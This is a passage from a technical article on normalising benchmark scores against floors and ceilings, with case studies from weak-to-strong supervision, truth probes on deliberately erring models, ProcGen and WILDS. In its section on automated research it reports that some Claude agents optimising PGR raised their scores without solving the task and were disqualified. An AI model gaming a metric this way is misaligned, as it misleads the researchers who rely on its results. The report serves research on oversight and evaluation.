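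SGR can be inflated because a zero-shot model may fail only by not producing answers in the expected form. Solved questions of any difficulty would correct the form, and the improvement would count towards SGR as successful learning from easy questions. Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivial examples in the right format, such as a question about what people use to wash dishes. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. The concern is greatest for GSM8k, where eight examples raised accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%.

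### A weak supervisor as the floor

The best-known score of this type is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model plays the part of the human supervisor and a large model the part of the more capable system. The experiment has three steps:

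1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels. Its accuracy on the test data is the weak performance, and its answers to further questions become the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The shift here is in the labels. The large model learns from labels with the small model's mistakes in them, and the test compares its answers with the correct ones. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out, the score is

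$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

A large model that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language-classification datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data for ChatGPT's reward model, a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On the language datasets, the largest often recovered more than half the gap. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the reward data, it was usually around 10%.

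They also tried adding a training term that rewards the student model for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened results for smaller students, and no technique in the paper worked in all three settings.

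Hase and colleagues did not use this floor because, in their experiments, a large model without any training on the task could greatly outperform a small model trained on it. Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model scores 80 zero-shot and 82 after training on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is 90. PGR is then 22/30, or 0.73, although training on those labels added only two of the 22 points. With a zero-shot floor, the score would be 2/10, or 0.20.

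Burns and colleagues considered the same possibility for their own results. On seven of the language datasets, they found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved drastically for the largest models, for which five solved examples in the prompt were competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels. Some of the high PGR for the largest students may therefore reflect performance that a simple prompt could already obtain. Still, the weak-supervisor floor suits Burns and colleagues' question of whether a system can outperform the supervisor whose labels it learned from. The zero-shot floor is better for measuring how much the labels helped.

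This floor also changes with the supervisor. With a ceiling of 90, a student that scores 75 under a supervisor scoring 60 has a PGR of 0.50. A student that scores 83 under a supervisor scoring 80 has a PGR of only 0.30, although it is eight points more accurate. PGR measures how far students surpass their supervisors, so comparing it across supervisors can rank the students' accuracy in the wrong order.

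Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, restate PGR for problems in which the model predicts a number. They measure a model $f$ by its excess risk $\mathrm{ER}(f)$, the expected squared difference between its predictions and the true function. With $f_w$ for the weak teacher, $f_{w2s}$ for the student trained on the teacher's labels and $f_c$ for the ceiling model,

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{ER}(f_w) - \mathrm{ER}(f_{w2s})}{\mathrm{ER}(f_w) - \mathrm{ER}(f_c)}.$$

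The terms swap places because lower risk is better. Excess risk excludes the error from noisy test labels. That error is the same for all three models, so it cancels, and ordinary squared error would give the same score. Accuracy generally would not give the same score, because it is not a linear function of squared error.

This form allowed Dong and colleagues to derive when PGR should be high. In their model, the teacher's predictions depend on $d_w$ independent directions in the data and the student's on $d_s$. A quantity $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures how far the two sets of directions overlap, and $N$ is the number of examples that the teacher labels. If both models can represent the task almost perfectly, and the features follow a Gaussian distribution, then

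$$\mathrm{PGR} \geq \left(1 - \frac{d_s}{N}\right)\left(1 - \frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{d_w}\right).$$

The teacher's errors in this setting come from noise in its training labels. The student inherits those errors along the shared directions, while errors along the other directions act like random noise and average out as $N$ grows. With the dimensions that Dong and colleagues used in their simulations ($d_w = 200$ and $d_s = 100$), the bound for very large $N$ is 0.95 when the overlap is 10 and 0.55 when it is 90.

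With an overlap of 90, the simulated student did better than its teacher but did not beat a strong model trained on the teacher's small set of labelled examples. If that strong model were the floor, the student's score would be zero or negative. A method can therefore have a respectable PGR and still not be worth using. Dong and colleagues report a comparison with this baseline alongside PGR.

### A floor trained to be wrong

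A floor can also represent a specific failure. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They made 12 such datasets and trained eight models on each. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations for Alice prompts and tested the probes on Bob prompts, to see whether they would still indicate the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

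They define the AUROC gap recovered as

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}},$$

where every AUROC measures how well a probe separates true from false answers. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. Both use the final layer of the model. A probe scores about 0 if it follows Bob's errors and about 1 if it is as accurate as a probe can be on Alice's questions.

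The best type of probe was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one from the prompt with the answer "true" and one with "false". It recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed. In a harder test, the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and it recovered 75%. Its average AUROC in that test was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The ratio score would have been 0.91, because it includes the 0.5 AUROC expected from random guessing.

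The average floor is close to 0.5, but the floors for individual datasets range from 0.26 to 0.89. A floor falls below 0.5 when Bob's answers are wrong more often than random answers would be, and a probe that guesses at random then gets a positive score. On the arithmetic dataset with the floor of 0.26, the ceiling is 0.82, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.5 would recover 43% of the gap. On the dataset about capital cities, where the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, the same probe would score about −1,000%. Narrow gaps also make real probes' scores erratic. Mallen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging AUROCs over datasets before they compute the overall score.

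The measure remains valid even though guessing scores 43%. A random probe is less wrong than one that repeats Bob's errors, and that may be what matters to someone worried about a deceptive model. But because guessing also scores above zero, a positive score is no evidence that a probe detects truth. Testing for that also requires a chance floor.

### The score as a target

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to maximise PGR by finding better ways to train a strong model (Qwen3-4B-Base) on labels from a weak one (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat). The agents worked mainly on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. They had no access to the test labels, but could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive the PGR.

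Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or 800 hours of work in total, at a cost of about $18,000. At that score, the strong model trained on weak labels was almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also measured five baselines on the same scale, including zero-shot prompting, and most scored around 0.2. The zero-shot result partly answers Hase and colleagues' objection, since it shows roughly where an untrained strong model falls on the scale.

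Because submissions were unlimited, the test data also served to select methods, so 0.97 is an optimistic figure. Results on other data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

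Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. PGR is no more open to such manipulation than accuracy, because each is a linear function of the other when the floor and ceiling are fixed. However, PGR is easier to misread. A value near 1 describes a result for one weak model, one strong model and one dataset, but readers can take it to mean that the problem is solved in general.

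In a follow-up study, Anthropic had Claude agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, and scored the agents by the "percentage of safety gap closed". The floor is the model before the agents' training and the ceiling is a perfect score on the benchmarks. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. Unlike the agents, the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

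With a perfect ceiling, the score has a simple interpretation:

$$\frac{A-F}{100-F} = 1 - \frac{100-A}{100-F}.$$

When the ceiling is perfect accuracy, the recovered share is the share of the starting model's errors that training removes. In the running example, with ERM as the starting model, M1 removes 37.5% of the errors on dataset A and 8.6% on dataset B, while M2 removes 15.0% and 25.7%. The means are 23.0% for M1 and 20.4% for M2, so M1 is ahead again. M2 was ahead with the same ERM floor when the oracle was the ceiling. The ranking changes because a perfect ceiling makes the gaps 40 points wide on A and 35 on B, so a point gained on B counts only slightly more than a point gained on A.

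For one experiment, Anthropic compares the result with a released model as well as with a perfect score. The agents started from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training, and closed 65% of the gap between its score and a perfect one. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8 had closed 72% of that gap, so the agents recovered about nine tenths of the gap between the early and released versions.

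### Measuring the floor

A calculated floor can differ from a measured one. Chance performance is often easy to calculate in classification but harder in other tasks, where researchers tend to leave it out or take it from an earlier paper. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined the consequences for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. ProcGen is a set of simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight games and tested them on 100 others. The test levels come from the same generator, so the shift is mild at most, but finding a floor poses the same problem as it does with OOD data.

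An agent's performance is its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. Keshari measured the floor by running a program that chose uniformly at random among the 15 possible actions, using the same test levels and evaluation code as for the trained agents. The average return from random play ranged from −2.66 in the game fruitbot to 3.28 in coinrun, so assuming a floor of zero would have been inaccurate for both games.

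The trained agents' scores relative to the measured floor, the average return of random play, depended on how they chose their actions. A trained network (the policy) assigns a probability to each action. The evaluation code can draw an action at random according to these probabilities (the sampled policy) or always take the most probable one (the greedy policy). In the game miner, random play had an average return of 1.17. The sampled policy reached 5.93, or 5.1 times the floor. With the same network weights, the greedy policy reached only 0.60 and was below the floor in all six training runs. One plausible reason is that a greedy agent can repeat the same failing sequence of moves indefinitely, while an agent that draws its actions at random eventually escapes, though Keshari did not establish the cause. In fruitbot the greedy policy did better than the sampled one, so no general correction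 converts one policy's score into the other's.

The floor makes a greedy return of 0.60 in miner evidence of a problem in the evaluation, when it would otherwise look like weak learning or poor transfer to new levels. Such a problem could easily go unnoticed. Of the 11 earlier ProcGen codebases that test on new levels, nine sample their actions without an explicit choice to do so at the point of evaluation.

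Results for the game heist look unremarkable unless they are compared with the floor, which is the return from random play. The sampled policy's return on new levels was 2.88 and random play's was 3.15, a difference well within the uncertainty. Longer training, with some other settings changed too, raised the return on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94, but the return on new levels was still only 3.00. The agents had learned to play the training levels but showed no measurable advantage over random play on new ones.

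Published normalised scores for ProcGen use a constant floor for each game, taken from the paper that introduced the benchmark. This floor comes from agents trained with the screen hidden. In Keshari's study, it is higher than the measured return from random play in all eight games on the test levels, and in seven of the eight on the training levels. The next table shows how this difference changes the sampled policies' scores in four games, with the published maximum as the ceiling.

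| Game | Published minimum | Random play | Trained agents | Score from published minimum | Score from random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coinrun | 5.0 | 3.28 | 5.72 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| miner | 1.5 | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| dodgeball | 1.5 | 0.47 | 1.09 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| heist | 3.5 | 3.15 | 2.88 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The choice between the published minimum and random play as the reference hardly matters in miner, but it more than doubles the score in coinrun and changes its sign in dodgeball. The published minimum has some justification, because an agent that cannot see the screen can still learn which actions usually lead to reward, and a useful agent should do better than that. Keshari acknowledges that the published minimum is the stricter reference and that beating random play in dodgeball or coinrun does not prove competence.

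Most agents in this study trained for 8 million steps, while the benchmark usually uses 25 million for these easier levels. They were therefore weaker than fully trained agents, which is partly why they scored near the floor in several games. But researchers often use early models or models trained with little compute, and measuring the floor took only minutes. For a classifier, the equivalent is to run a trivial model through the same evaluation code, such as one that always predicts "empty" for the wildlife photographs in WILDS.

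## Which reference counts as the ceiling

A ceiling depends on which data the reference model is trained on and which data it is tested on. For an oracle, both come from the test distribution, but researchers often have too few labelled test examples to train one. Koh and colleagues describe five possible references for WILDS and call them all "in-distribution" performance, even those measured on test data. The last column below shows which reference they use in their main results.

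| Setting | Training data | Evaluation data | WILDS datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test distributions | Test distribution | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Held-out data from the training distribution | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together, instead of the worst group | CivilComments, Amazon |
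| Random split | Both, shuffled together | Held-out part of the same mixture | OGB-MolPCBA |

**Test-to-test** is the full oracle, which controls for the difficulty of the test data. A fair comparison needs about as many labelled examples from the test distribution as the ordinary model had for training, plus those kept for testing. No WILDS dataset has that many, but researchers can avoid the shortage when they can generate the data. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) starts from a pool of generated images and shifts the training set instead of the test set, by changing class proportions or adding noise. It tests every model on the same unshifted images, so the model trained without a shift is a test-to-test reference.

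**Mixed-to-test** replaces some of the training examples with an equal number taken from the test set. It still controls for difficulty and needs fewer labels, but it leaves less data for testing. It may also set the ceiling too low, because the model has to fit two distributions at once. This effect was small on FMoW, a satellite image dataset in which models are tested on later years. Mixed training lowered average accuracy on the earlier images only from 59.7% to 59.0%, and raised it on the later ones from 53.0% to 57.4%.

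**Train-to-train** is the easiest setting to run, since one trained model supplies both scores, but it does not control for difficulty. Koh and colleagues consider it adequate when a dataset has many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. iWildCam, with wildlife photographs from 323 cameras, and Py150, with code from 8,421 repositories, meet both conditions. Camelyon17, the tumour data, meets neither, since it has only five hospitals and Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. The same models scored 84.9% at another hospital that was absent from the training data, although its images were used to decide when to stop training.

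Other benchmarks use this setting too. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compute a "shift gap", which is a model's accuracy on the test distribution minus its accuracy on the training distribution. Across their 15 tasks, the gap was strongly related to how much the proportions of the two labels changed. Such a change also alters the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, so part of the gap may be a change in difficulty. In *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph data, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) took an ID test set from the training domains but also made a version of each dataset without any shift, which provides another reference.

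A train-to-train ceiling can also include accuracy that comes from a spurious correlation. If the ceiling is ERM's 87.4% accuracy on the Colored MNIST training sets, a model that read every digit perfectly and ignored colour would have a ratio score of only 75/87.4, or 0.86.

The **average** setting suits data with many small groups, where training a separate oracle for each is impractical. In CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black identity, too few to train an accurate model on them alone. The drawback is that some groups' comments may be inherently harder to classify or have noisier labels, and this setting treats any such difference as an effect of the shift.

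On Amazon, a dataset of product reviews, the average can be too high a ceiling even for a model that is equally reliable for every reviewer. The task is to predict a review's star rating, and the metric is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. ERM scores 53.8 on this metric, and the reference is its average accuracy of 71.9. Each test reviewer contributes only 75 reviews, so even if ERM were equally reliable for everyone, some reviewers would get a low accuracy by chance. Koh and colleagues calculate that the 10th percentile would then be 65.4. ERM's ratio is 0.75 with the average as the ceiling and 0.82 with 65.4.

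Finally, a **random split** shuffles all the data and divides them again, which is simple but changes the test set. Koh and colleagues use it for OGB-MolPCBA, where the task is to predict the biological activity of molecules and each domain is a molecular structure. Each structure in the official test set has only one molecule, so a test domain cannot be divided between training and testing. For the same reason, the random split still tests the model on many structures it has not seen, so it probably understates the effect of the shift.

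### When the test data are harder

In GlobalWheat, a dataset of wheat-head photographs, the training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America and Australia. ERM scored 77.1 on held-out European photographs and 51.2 on the test photographs, a difference of 25.9 points. Some of that difference could arise because the test fields are harder, rather than because of the shift.

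To separate the two effects, Koh and colleagues replaced European training photographs with half of the photographs from each test session, and tested on the other half. This mixed-to-test model scored 63.3, and the ordinary model scored 49.6 on the same photographs. The shift therefore accounts for about 14 of the 26 points. Most of the rest appears to come from the test photographs being harder, although a model trained only on the test regions might have scored above 63.3.

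The difference is clearer for single locations. On one set of photographs from Maricopa in the United States, where leaves hid some of the wheat heads, the mixed model scored only 34.7 and the ordinary model 16.0. The ordinary model's ratio score there is 0.21 if the ceiling is the European score and 0.46 if it is the mixed model's score. In Saskatoon in Canada, the mixed model scored 78.3 and the ordinary model 77.1, so the shift hardly mattered.

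### Gaps and ratios in WILDS

The next table gives the main ERM results from 2021. The ratio is the OOD score divided by the reference.

| Dataset | Task | Metric | Reference | OOD | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 0.61 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 0.75 |
| Amazon | Review ratings | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | 0.75 |
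| FMoW | Land use | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 0.66 |
| iWildCam | Animal species | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 0.66 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 0.78 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatments of cells | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 0.75 |
| Py150 | Code completion | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | 0.90 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Activity of molecules | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | 0.79 |
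| PovertyMap | Wealth of villages | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The datasets rank differently by gap than by ratio. Camelyon17 loses more points than iWildCam, 22.9 against 16.0, but keeps a larger share of its reference score, 0.75 against 0.66. Py150 and OGB-MolPCBA lose about the same number of points, but Py150 keeps 0.90 of its reference score and OGB-MolPCBA keeps 0.79. PovertyMap's gap cannot be compared with the others because it is a difference between correlations.

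The ratios are not strictly comparable either, because the references differ in kind. Koh and colleagues measured both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test reference for several datasets, so we can see how much the choice matters. The OOD scores for Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat differ slightly between the two comparisons because the mixed setting removes some data from the test set.

| Dataset | Train-to-train reference | Ratio | Mixed-to-test reference | Ratio |
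|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 58.3 | 0.55 | 48.6 | 0.66 |
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 | 0.66 | 63.3 | 0.78 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 0.75 | 82.9 | 0.86 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 0.83 | 39.8 | 0.75 |

RxRx1 keeps the largest share of the four datasets with train-to-train references, but a smaller share than GlobalWheat and Camelyon17 with mixed-to-test references. Switching to mixed-to-test references lowers RxRx1's share and raises the others' because only RxRx1 has test data that are slightly easier than its training data. Its test data contain fewer images of a rare cell type on which the models do badly.

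On FMoW, the train-to-train ratio compares different parts of the world because the metric is accuracy in the worst region. On images from the training years, Asia and Europe have the lowest accuracies, at just under 59%, and Africa has 69.1%. On the later images, Africa has the lowest accuracy, at 32.3%. The ratio for Africa alone would be 0.47 instead of 0.55.

### How to train the oracle

Even a reference measured on the right test data depends on how much data the oracle was trained on. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added large sets of unlabelled examples to WILDS. Where true labels for these examples existed, the researchers also trained ERM with them. On FMoW, where the added images came from the test period, this model had a worst-region accuracy of 58.7%, ten points above the mixed-to-test reference. It also used data augmentation, but augmentation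 raised ordinary ERM by only about a point, so most of the difference probably comes from the additional labelled images. Ordinary ERM with augmentation scored 34.8%, which is 0.72 of the mixed-to-test ceiling and 0.59 of the higher one.

Either ceiling is legitimate, depending on what the score is meant to measure. An oracle trained on the same number of examples as the methods shows how much the shift lowers performance. An oracle trained on as many examples as possible shows how much room for improvement remains. Papers should report the size of the oracle's training set with each score so that readers can tell which of these it measures.

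The reference score also depends on tuning. Koh and colleagues chose learning rates and other settings for OOD performance and reused them for the reference models, so their references are slightly too low. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that minor changes to these settings improved the WILDS baselines by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. They also found that the best settings depended on the metric, so a reference tuned for average accuracy may be too low for worst-region accuracy. If researchers tune their own method carefully but train the oracle with default settings, the method's normalised score goes up even though the method has not improved.

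The oracle should also have the same architecture, pretraining and augmentation as the methods, which is difficult when the methods themselves differ. *CURVE* (2026) studies how well models of road scenes transfer from simulated to real data. Its oracle is an earlier method, RS2G, which reaches 64.35% accuracy when trained on all the labelled real data. The new method, CURVE, reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the labels, so its ratio score is 1. But CURVE reaches 65.50% when trained on all the labels, and 58.50% without any real labels. With 58.50% as the floor, the version trained on a tenth of the labels recovers 100% of the gap to the RS2G oracle, but 84% of the gap to CURVE trained on all the labels.

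A single ceiling per dataset is better for comparing methods, even if it suits some methods less well. If each method had its own ceiling, a weak network could get a high score because its oracle is also weak. Pretraining complicates this, because a pretrained network may already have seen some of the test data.

A ceiling measured with one kind of network is weak evidence of the highest accuracy possible on a task. The mixed-to-test reference for RxRx1 is 39.8%, but the best entrants in an earlier competition on the original version of the data had nearly perfect accuracy on the same test batches. They had larger images with more colour channels, used bigger networks, combined two images of each sample and exploited regularities in the experimental design. A ratio score of 0.75 on RxRx1 therefore means three quarters of the accuracy that one standard network achieved on reduced images.

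### Scores above 1

On Camelyon17, a later method beat the mixed-to-test reference of 82.9%. Koh and colleagues had warned that this figure was probably too low, because their oracle's training data included only one slide from the test hospital. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports 91.4% for a network pre-trained with SwAV on unlabelled images from the test hospital. The network's ratio score is 1.10, and it recovers about 170% of the gap when the ordinary ERM result of 70.8% is the floor.

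ERM with data augmentation reached 82.0% in the same study, closing about 93% of the gap without any data from the test hospital. Hospitals stain their tissue differently, and the augmentation varied the colours of the training images, so it directly addressed the main cause of the shift. The oracle was trained without augmentation and might well have scored higher with it, which would lower the 93%.

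Chance can also push a score above 1. The Camelyon17 oracle's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.8 points over ten training runs, so the standard error of its mean is about 3 points. Lowering the ceiling by one standard error would raise the ordinary model's ratio score from 0.86 to 0.89, and raising the ceiling by the same amount would reduce the score to 0.83.

*Cross-Domain Tracker Adaptation Without Target-Domain Labels via Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a study of software that follows people through video, takes its ceiling from an oracle that uses the correct answers for each test video. On one video this oracle scored 0.372, but an adapted tracker without those answers scored 0.393, and even an oracle transferred unchanged from a different dataset scored 0.374. The ceiling for that video was evidently not the best result available. This problem isn't visible in the mean over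 four videos, where the oracle scored 0.357 and the best adapted tracker scored 0.349.

*Tape* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning when the rules of an environment change, states explicitly what such a score means. Its oracle is a planning program with a limited computing budget, and the score is

$$\mathrm{ON}(p) = 100\,\frac{p}{p_{\text{oracle}}},$$

where $p$ is the agent's performance and $p_{\text{oracle}}$ the planner's. A value above 100 means that the agent did better than this planner with this budget. It does not mean that the agent exceeded what is possible. The paper also restricts comparisons to runs with the same mix of rules, the same starting states and the same number of steps, and recommends measuring the planner again whenever any of these change.

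Capping scores at 1, as the 2024 truth-probe study did, prevents one weak oracle from dominating an average. But it hides the evidence that the oracle is weak, so the uncapped values should also be available.

### A trained oracle or the best observed score

Researchers can use the best score that any method has achieved on the test data as the ceiling, instead of training an oracle. This requires no extra training, and no method in the comparison can score above 1. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of reference for medical images. The study tested methods that learn from labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another, in eleven combinations of brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. Its trained oracle, TargetOnly, learned from labelled images from the second source. For each combination, the researchers also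 used the test labels to find the best of roughly 1,500 saved models, a form of oracle model selection.

On average, TargetOnly had a balanced accuracy of 87.5% and the best saved model 84.5%. But the best saved model scored higher in four of the eleven combinations, including a transfer between two sets of brain scans, ADNI-1 and ADNI-2.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Share of gap, ceiling 90.9 | Share of gap, ceiling 93.2 |
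|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the new source | 88.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AD2A, the best single method | 92.1 | 1.44 | 0.78 |
| TargetOnly | 90.9 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Best saved model | 93.2 | 1.85 | 1.00 |

Xiong and colleagues did not tune TargetOnly extensively. They also point out that it learned only from the new source, while the other methods also had labelled images from the original source. The best saved model, by contrast, may owe part of its lead to luck, because researchers selected and scored it on the same brain scans, about 100 at a time.

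In several combinations, TargetOnly scored lower than the model trained without the new source. The denominator of the gap-recovered score is then negative, so better methods get lower scores. If the floor is 88 and the ceiling is 86, a method that scores 90 gets $(90-88)/(86-88) = -1$, and one that scores 92 gets $-2$.

The best observed score also has a drawback. Unlike a trained oracle's score, it depends on which methods are compared. If M1 and M2 are the only robust methods in the running example, the ceilings are 75 on dataset A and 74 on dataset B. With ERM as the floor, M1 scores 1.00 and 0.33, a mean of 0.67, and M2 scores 0.40 and 1.00, a mean of 0.70. If a method M3 that scores 62 on A and 76 on B is added, the ceiling on B rises to 76. M1's mean then falls to 0.64 and M2's to 0.61, so M1 ranks above M2 even though neither method's accuracy has changed.

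Scores are also high when the competing methods are weak. If M1 were the only robust method, it would define both ceilings and score 1.00 on each dataset, even though it is 12 points below the oracle on B. The best observed score is therefore a suitable ceiling for a fixed set of methods compared once, but less so for a leaderboard, where a new entry can change every old score.

### How much the ceiling changes the ranking

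In the running example, M2 leads when ERM is the floor and the oracles are the ceilings. The next table changes only the ceiling on dataset B, so the scores on dataset A stay at 0.50 for M1 and 0.20 for M2.

| Ceiling on B | M1 on B | M2 on B | M1 mean | M2 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 85 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 90 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

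The methods tie at a ceiling of 85, and M1 leads at 90. A five-point change is therefore enough to remove M2's lead, and the two published ceilings for Camelyon17 differ by more than that, as do the two for FMoW. Lowering the ceiling on dataset A from 90 to below 82.5 also puts M1 ahead.

The sensitivity depends on the width of the gap. For a small change $\Delta C$ in the ceiling, the relative changes in the ratio score $r$ and the gap-recovered score $g$ are approximately

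$$\frac{\Delta r}{r} \approx -\frac{\Delta C}{C}, \qquad \frac{\Delta g}{g} \approx -\frac{\Delta C}{C-F}.$$

On dataset B, where the ceiling is 80 and ERM scores 65, raising the ceiling by one point lowers every ratio score by about 1% and every gap-recovered score by about 6%. Using ERM as the floor makes the gap narrow, so small errors in the ceiling have a large effect on gap-recovered scores. With chance as the floor, the gap on B is twice as wide, and M2 would still lead even if B's ceiling were 100.

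When the ceiling is uncertain, the simplest precaution is to rank the methods using several plausible values. If the order changes, the normalised means do not establish which method is better.

### What recent studies report

Many domain adaptation studies publish the numbers needed for this calculation. *ADATIME* (2022), a benchmark for time series, lists a model trained on the target domain as the upper bound and a model trained only on the source domain as the lower bound. Across its five datasets, the upper bound ranges from 72.09 to 100.00, and the gap between the bounds ranges from 20 to 49 points. A point gained on the dataset with the narrowest gap would therefore count about 2.4 times as much as a point gained on the dataset with the widest. *Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) also reports a lower bound and an oracle trained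 with target-domain labels.

Copying a floor or ceiling from another study is risky even when the datasets have the same name. *UDA-Bench* (2024) took the published code for several adaptation methods, switched off the adaptation and trained each on the source data alone. The results should have matched, but they differed between codebases. Combining a ceiling from one codebase with a method's score from another would include this difference in the normalised score.

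*VFM-UDA++* (2025) adds a "cross-domain oracle" as a more realistic upper limit than the standard oracle. The task is to label every pixel of a street scene. In the best-known test, models train on images from a video game and are evaluated on photographs of real streets. With the same large pretrained network, a model trained only on the source images scores 71.8 and the standard oracle scores 85.0. The cross-domain oracle falls noticeably short of the standard one, possibly in part because the datasets are annotated differently. If annotators of two datasets draw the edge of a pavement differently, only a model trained on the target's labels can learn the target's convention.

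The choice between these ceilings would strongly affect gap-recovered scores, because the gap is only 13.2 points wide. Lowering the ceiling by two points would raise every score by 18%. It would also bring the ceiling closer to what methods without target labels might achieve. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a benchmark that needs no test labels, out of the same concern for what such methods can achieve.

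## The argument that normalised scores are comparable

In the running example, with chance as the floor, M1 scores 0.813 on dataset A and M2 scores 0.800 on dataset B. It is tempting to conclude that the two methods have done about equally well. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Measuring accuracy against a ceiling removes the errors that no method could avoid.
2. A method that never sees the test distribution could reach the ceiling.
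3. Equal fractions of the distance to the ceiling are equal achievements.

If all three are true, equal normalised scores on different datasets are equal achievements.

### Errors that no method could avoid

Learning theory has a standard way to leave out unavoidable error. The risk of a model $h$ on a distribution $P$, written $R_P(h)$, is its expected loss on examples from $P$. Its excess risk, or regret, is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model in a set $\mathcal{H}$ achieves on the same distribution:

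$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(h) = R_P(h) - \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R_P(h').$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. When the ceiling $C$ is the best accuracy in $\mathcal{H}$, a method with accuracy $A$ has a regret of $C - A$. Both normalised scores fall short of 1 by this regret divided by a constant for the dataset:

$$1 - r = \frac{C-A}{C}, \qquad 1 - g = \frac{C-A}{C-F}.$$

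*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) uses regret to choose a model that has to work on several distributions. The usual approach, distributionally robust optimisation (which includes group DRO), minimises the model's highest risk across the distributions. Noise raises the risk of every model, so the noisiest distribution can determine the choice even when the models hardly differ on it. Minimax regret optimisation instead minimises the model's highest regret.

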